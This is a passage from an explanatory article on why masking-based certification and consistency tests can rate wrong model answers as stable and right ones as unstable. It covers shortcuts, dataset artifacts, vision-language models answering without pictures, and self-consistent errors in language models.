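None of these proofs uses the correct label. The broken classifier from earlier, which labels every review positive, would therefore qualify for a certificate on every review, including the negative ones it gets wrong, at any mask rate that allows one. In their benchmark, Zeng and colleagues certify only correct answers, which they can do because the test texts have labels. A new text has no label to check against, so the same calculation can certify a wrong answer as well as a right one.

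An answer that stays the same can also become wrong if a replacement changes the meaning of the input. The certificate for one replacement covers changing "superb" to "dreadful" as well as "film" to "movie". Zeng and colleagues exclude changes of meaning from their definition of an attack, but the vote count doesn't distinguish them from other replacements. In a maths problem, replacing "five apples" with "seven apples" usually changes the right answer, and a model certified to keep its original correct answer would then be guaranteed to get the new version wrong.

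Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed this happening in real models. They made small changes to inputs that altered the correct class according to human judges, while certifiably robust models provably kept their old answers. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made models worse at responding to such changes. A larger certificate is therefore not always better, and the right size depends on how many changes it takes to alter the meaning. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that one size may not suit a whole dataset, because some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others.

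The problem is worst when the evidence is a single word. Suppose "love" is the only positive word in a review, and the model answers "positive" only when it can see that word. The label's share of the vote can't be higher than the share of copies in which "love" is visible. D subtracts that same share when an attacker changes the word, so nothing is left and no certificate is possible. If the review does get a valid certificate, then in more than half of all copies "love" must be hidden and the model must still answer "positive".

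## When is a stable answer wrong, or an unstable one right?

Random masking is much less likely to remove all the evidence for an answer when that evidence appears many times. Suppose a negative film review names a famous director four times, and a classifier labels it positive because reviews of the director's earlier films in its training data were usually positive. At a mask rate of 0.3, the probability that a masked copy loses all four mentions is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If any one mention is enough to produce the wrong label, more than 99% of copies will receive it. With 100 copies, there is a 44% chance that every copy still contains the name.

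The classifier correctly labels another review negative, but that label depends on the "not" in "not worth the ticket". At the same mask rate, 30% of copies lose the "not", and the label may then change to positive. The wrong answer has an expected flip rate of 0.008 and the right one has 0.3, so the test rates the wrong answer as more trustworthy. Making more copies only makes the estimates of these rates more precise. Raising the mask rate to 0.7 doesn't fix the ranking, since the flip rates become 0.24 for the wrong answer and 0.7 for the right one.

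### Shortcuts that survive the mask

The director's name is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data without being a valid reason for it. A visible backdoor trigger has a similar effect, but an attacker put it there. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) mentions a skin-cancer detector that relied on rulers, which were in the photographs because dermatologists already suspected cancer. One mask can cover a ruler, but a shortcut such as blue sky extends over many patches, and random masking almost always leaves some of them visible.

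Carter and colleagues looked for the least information that image classifiers need to keep their answers. They repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss least reduced the model's confidence, until only 5% of the picture remained. For the small pictures in CIFAR-10, that is about 51 pixels. One convolutional network gave these results:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete pictures | 95.2% |
| 5% of pixels, chosen by the search | 94.8% |
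| 5% of pixels, chosen at random | 10.1% |

The network was slightly more confident on the chosen pixels than on complete pictures. Four people who classified pictures reduced to such pixels were right only 19% of the time, on average. New networks trained only on such pixels reached 95.0% accuracy on test pictures reduced in the same way, so the patterns were not just a quirk of one overconfident network.

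The last row of the table limits what this experiment implies for masking tests. The 10.1% there is no better than guessing among ten classes, so random masks at the same rate would change most answers. An answer can stay the same without any evidence that a person would recognise, but here it did so because the search chose the mask to preserve it. The experiments also used convolutional networks, so the numbers may differ for transformers.

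Another result from Carter and colleagues challenges the idea behind masking tests more directly. They measured how many pixels a network needed to reach a given confidence in its original answer. The networks needed fewer pixels for wrong answers than for right ones, even though they were less confident in the wrong answers when shown complete pictures. So wrong answers can withstand more masking than right ones when a search chooses which pixels to mask.

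A tester can check for a suspected shortcut by hiding every instance of it at once. Treating the four mentions of the director as one unit raises the chance of hiding them all from 0.8% to 30%. In a photograph, the tester can hide everything except the object, as Luo and colleagues do with their crops. A changed answer then suggests that the model was relying on something irrelevant, unless the mask itself caused the change. But hiding the background won't expose a meaningless pattern within the object, and an unchanged answer may also be wrong for some other reason.

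### Answers based on part of the input

Some tasks require a model to combine two inputs, but the model can often guess the answer from one. In SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs used earlier to test ADDMU, the model must decide whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

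The clues came from the people who wrote the hypotheses. To contradict a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one of them wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" were not very common, but they were strong signs of contradiction, while neutral hypotheses tended to be long. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a hypothesis-only model relied on similar negative words to predict contradiction, with an average confidence of 0.84. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also found comparable clues in hypotheses written by language models.

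Models that receive both sentences seem to use these clues too. The best of three models Gururangan and colleagues tested was right on 93.4% of the pairs the hypothesis-only classifier got right, but only 72.7% of the others. If a model relies entirely on the hypothesis, hiding words in the premise can't change its answer, so the answer will look stable whether it is right or wrong.

Questions about pictures have the same weakness, though its extent varies by test. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored between 57% and 94% with the pictures and between 49% and 60% without them. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which requires expert knowledge. It explains that the wording sometimes gives away the answer and that some questions need only general knowledge. But in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026),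 six open models scored only 1% to 9% without pictures.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show why ordinary training allows a model to ignore pictures. The best possible model that ignores them has a higher average training loss than the best model that uses them, but the difference is only the information that the picture adds to the question:

> extra loss = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, picture)

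If 95% of the bananas in the training pictures are yellow and the rest are green, a model that ignores the picture has an extra loss of 0.199 nats on questions about their colour, which is the entropy of the colour. If the two colours were equally common, the extra loss would be 0.693 nats. Training therefore does little to make the model use the picture when most answers are predictable without it.

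Withholding the relevant evidence can reveal this problem, because a good model should express doubt without it. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, by asking them about pictures without supplying any. The models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average.

Ahmed and colleagues tested 1,000 questions with the right picture, a black picture, a wrong picture of the same kind and a wrong picture from another field. Standard models answered as if the evidence were valid in 45% to 88% of cases with a black or wrong picture. Training them to decline such questions reduced this to between 3% and 18%. But the trained models also declined to answer in 3.5% to 25% of cases with the right picture, across four training runs of the same model.

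The trained models stopped making this mistake with black pictures, and most of the remaining failures involved wrong pictures of the same kind. A tester should therefore try a plausible wrong picture as well as a blank one, because a model can learn to decline blank pictures without learning to use real ones.

A confident answer without the picture doesn't prove that the model ignored the picture when it had one. For this reason, *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares answers with and without the picture but treats the result as only an indirect measure. Removing the picture can also change how a model handles the text. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that LLaVA did worse on text-only questions than Vicuna, the language model it is built on.

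On multiple-choice questions, a model may also prefer options in certain positions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that this preference explained part of a model's consistency on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the model's majority answers from 50% to 29%. A tester can shuffle the options to detect such a preference, or remove the question but keep the options and any picture, as *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) does. An answer that passes both checks depends on the question and the content of the options, but it may still be wrong.

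### Evidence that has no effect

A model may use most of its input and still ignore the word that determines the answer. Feng, Wallace and colleagues showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) with a method called input reduction. They repeatedly removed the word that mattered least to the model's confidence, as long as the answer stayed the same. At each step, they also tried removing other unimportant words to find the shortest versions. They shortened only the question or hypothesis and left the passage, premise or picture intact.

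| Task | Average words left | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 2.3 | 80.6% | 31.7% |
| Questions about a picture (VQA) | 2.3 | 76.1% | 40.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI), where the premise implies the hypothesis | 1.5 (all pairs) | 76.4% | 27.7% |

The SQuAD scores give partial credit for overlapping words. People lost much of their accuracy on the shortened inputs, while the models kept the same answers by design, usually with little loss of confidence. One question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", was cut to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

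In another example, a passage describes where two football teams trained, the Panthers at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. Asked "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the model correctly answered Stanford. Input reduction removed "Broncos" first. Without that word, a person could not tell which team the question was about, but the model's answer and confidence barely changed.

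Feng and colleagues used models from before transformers were widely used, and they chose the removals that best preserved each answer, so we can't infer from their results how often current models behave this way under random masking. But the problem came partly from how the models were trained. When they trained the models to be uncertain about shortened inputs, the average shortened SQuAD question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on complete questions.

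Replacing a decisive word is a stronger check than hiding it, because the tester knows what the new answer should be. If "Panthers" replaces "Broncos", the answer should change to San Jose State. A model that still answers Stanford isn't using the team's name, even though its original answer was right.

A correct change in the answer doesn't prove that the model understands the word. An SNLI classifier might stop predicting contradiction when "not" is removed only because it has learned to associate "not" with that label. The tester can check for this shortcut with a case where it gives the wrong answer. "The shop is closed" implies "The shop is not open", so a classifier that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction would get this pair wrong. This check works only for shortcuts that the tester has thought of.

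A model can also ignore its own written reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model's stated confidence depends on the reasoning before it. The study used Qwen3-VL-4B, which answers questions about pictures, and a version of it trained to give better-calibrated confidence scores. Each model wrote its reasoning and answer, then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Yang and colleagues then hid 25%, 50%, 75% or all of this text from the model's attention and asked for the rating again.

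Confidence fell slightly as the hidden share rose to 75%, then increased when everything was hidden. Across ten sets of questions, hiding all the text lowered the original model's confidence by an average of 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the calibrated model's by 0.012. A single error in the picture description, reasoning or answer lowered confidence by only 0.059 in the original model and 0.053 in the calibrated one.

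The models' own expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck", didn't consistently lower confidence either. In the original model, confidence changed by at most 0.02 after 78.5% of them.

Calibration training had nevertheless made the ratings much more useful for finding errors. Their average AUROC rose from 0.537 to 0.764, and their expected calibration error fell from 0.432 to 0.116. The ratings may mostly reflect how hard a type of question usually is, rather than any check of the particular solution. High confidence can be reasonable even with the reasoning hidden, since the model still has the question and picture. But if the stated confidence stays the same when a tester hides the reasoning, it is not good evidence that the reasoning was sound. The study covers models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and mostly mathematical questions, so larger models may behave differently.

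### False facts stored in the model

Some wrong answers come from false information that the model learned in training, and masking the question does little to test that information. If a model has learned that bats are blind, it will answer "yes" to "Are bats blind?" and probably also to "___ bats blind?".

The best evidence on stable but wrong answers comes from asking a model the same question repeatedly. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Its AUROC for finding the model's errors was only 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, because models often repeat these misconceptions confidently.

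In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question a model had answered wrongly. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. On two collections of trivia and science questions, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for the other errors.

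This drop is partly built into the definition, because selecting errors on which every sample agrees leaves almost no disagreement to measure. The drop in other methods is more informative. For example, the AUROC of the answer's own probability fell from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

Reasoning can also make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, so the trained weights were identical. To measure how similar the wrong answers to a question were, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of them, picked at random, would match:

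> C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is how many of them give answer a. If four of six wrong answers are identical and the other two differ from them and from each other, C is 12/30, or 0.4. Turning on reasoning raised the average C in all ten comparisons. On a set of 500 maths problems, it rose from 0.297 to 0.487 for the 32-billion-parameter model. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from an average of 37% to 14%. The remaining wrong answers agreed with each other more often, so they were harder to detect by looking for disagreement.

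The error rate among consistent answers depends on the model and how hard the questions are. In Arana and colleagues' tests, only 9.5% of unanimous answers were wrong. Ding found that GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, was wrong on 48% of GPQA questions for which at least 80% of its answers agreed. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimate that 81% to 93% of the agreement in such wrong majorities comes from stable preferences for particular wrong options, so asking the same question again mostly measures these preferences.

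Small disturbances inside the model may not reveal these errors either. In *False Fixed Points*, Okutomi (2025) disturbed the hidden states of three open models and found that confident wrong answers were not systematically more sensitive to this than confident right ones.

A model can also make a confident error without having stored a falsehood. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then added new introductions, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Some of the answers became wrong, and 10% to 40% of these errors had confidence above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In later experiments, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found a range of 9% to 43%.

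Masking could help with these errors because the added text causes them. Removing the whole introduction leaves only the question, which the model originally answered correctly, while hiding random words would leave most of the introduction in place. If the answer is still wrong with only the question visible, the model is more likely to have stored false information, but it may also have misunderstood the question.

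For false facts, a second model is a more useful check. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They also found that adding internal signals from Llama-3.1-70B raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.825 to 0.879.

Other evidence suggests that models share more of their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. This is compatible with the 9.6% because that figure also counts the many cases where the second model was right or gave inconsistent answers. Ding found that GPT and Claude models also shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict, at least among the smaller models.

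How much agreement between the models helps depends on this overlap. Suppose 10% of one model's stable answers are wrong, and a second model agrees with 85% of the right ones. If the second model repeats 10% of the wrong answers, only 1.3% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If it repeats 60%, that figure rises to 7.3%. A tester still needs a reliable source to find out which model is right when they disagree, and to catch any misconception they share.

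### Right answers that should change

Many correct answers are unstable because masking removes something essential. The risk depends on how many pieces of evidence the answer needs and how often each appears. These are the shares of copies that lose necessary evidence when each word has a 30% chance of being hidden:

| Evidence | Copies that lose it |
|---|---|
| A name that appears three times | 2.7% |
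| One "not", or a name that appears once | 30% |
| Two numbers, both needed | 51% |
| Five numbers, all needed | 83% |

A perfect solver would look unreliable on a maths problem with five necessary numbers. Even at a mask rate of 10%, 41% of copies would lose at least one of them. Code and logic puzzles can have the same problem, because a single missing symbol may change the result. Comparing flip rates across tasks can therefore be misleading, even with the same model and masking policy.

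Masking is also more likely to remove essential information from short inputs, because they usually mention each thing only once. "Who wrote Middlemarch?" becomes unanswerable if the title is masked, whereas a long article about the novel probably repeats the title. If a tester uses one threshold for all lengths, the system may abstain on easy short questions and accept wrong answers to long ones. Separate thresholds for different lengths and tasks would help, but setting them requires enough labelled examples of each.

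A better test separates the copies that keep the decisive evidence from those that lose it. These two invented classifiers both correctly label the "not worth the ticket" review, and both have a flip rate of 30% over 100 copies:

| Copies | Classifier A flips | Classifier B flips |
|---|---|---|
| 70 copies that keep "not" | 2 | 21 |
| 30 copies that lose "not" | 28 | 9 |

Classifier A nearly always changes its answer for a good reason. Classifier B changes its answer equally often whether or not the decisive word is masked, so its instability is a real warning. This comparison requires someone to mark the evidence, or to read the masked copies and decide what each one supports. Anyone judging the copies should be able to answer "can't tell", because a copy without the decisive word may not support any label.

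It takes less work to record which words are hidden when the answer flips and show a person only those words. If nearly all the flips occur when "not" is hidden, the person can quickly see why. This method may miss evidence that depends on several words together. It also can't rule out that classifier A treats every "not" as a sign of a negative review, since that shortcut would produce the same results. Testing the classifier on "not bad at all" would help show whether it uses this shortcut or takes account of what "not" modifies.

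Some right answers change even when only irrelevant words are masked, because the model was close to choosing another answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues found that models gave many correct answers with low certainty, even on questions selected because the models consistently answered them correctly when asked directly. A tester can identify such borderline answers by masking only irrelevant words, but this test can't distinguish a right answer given with little confidence from a lucky guess.
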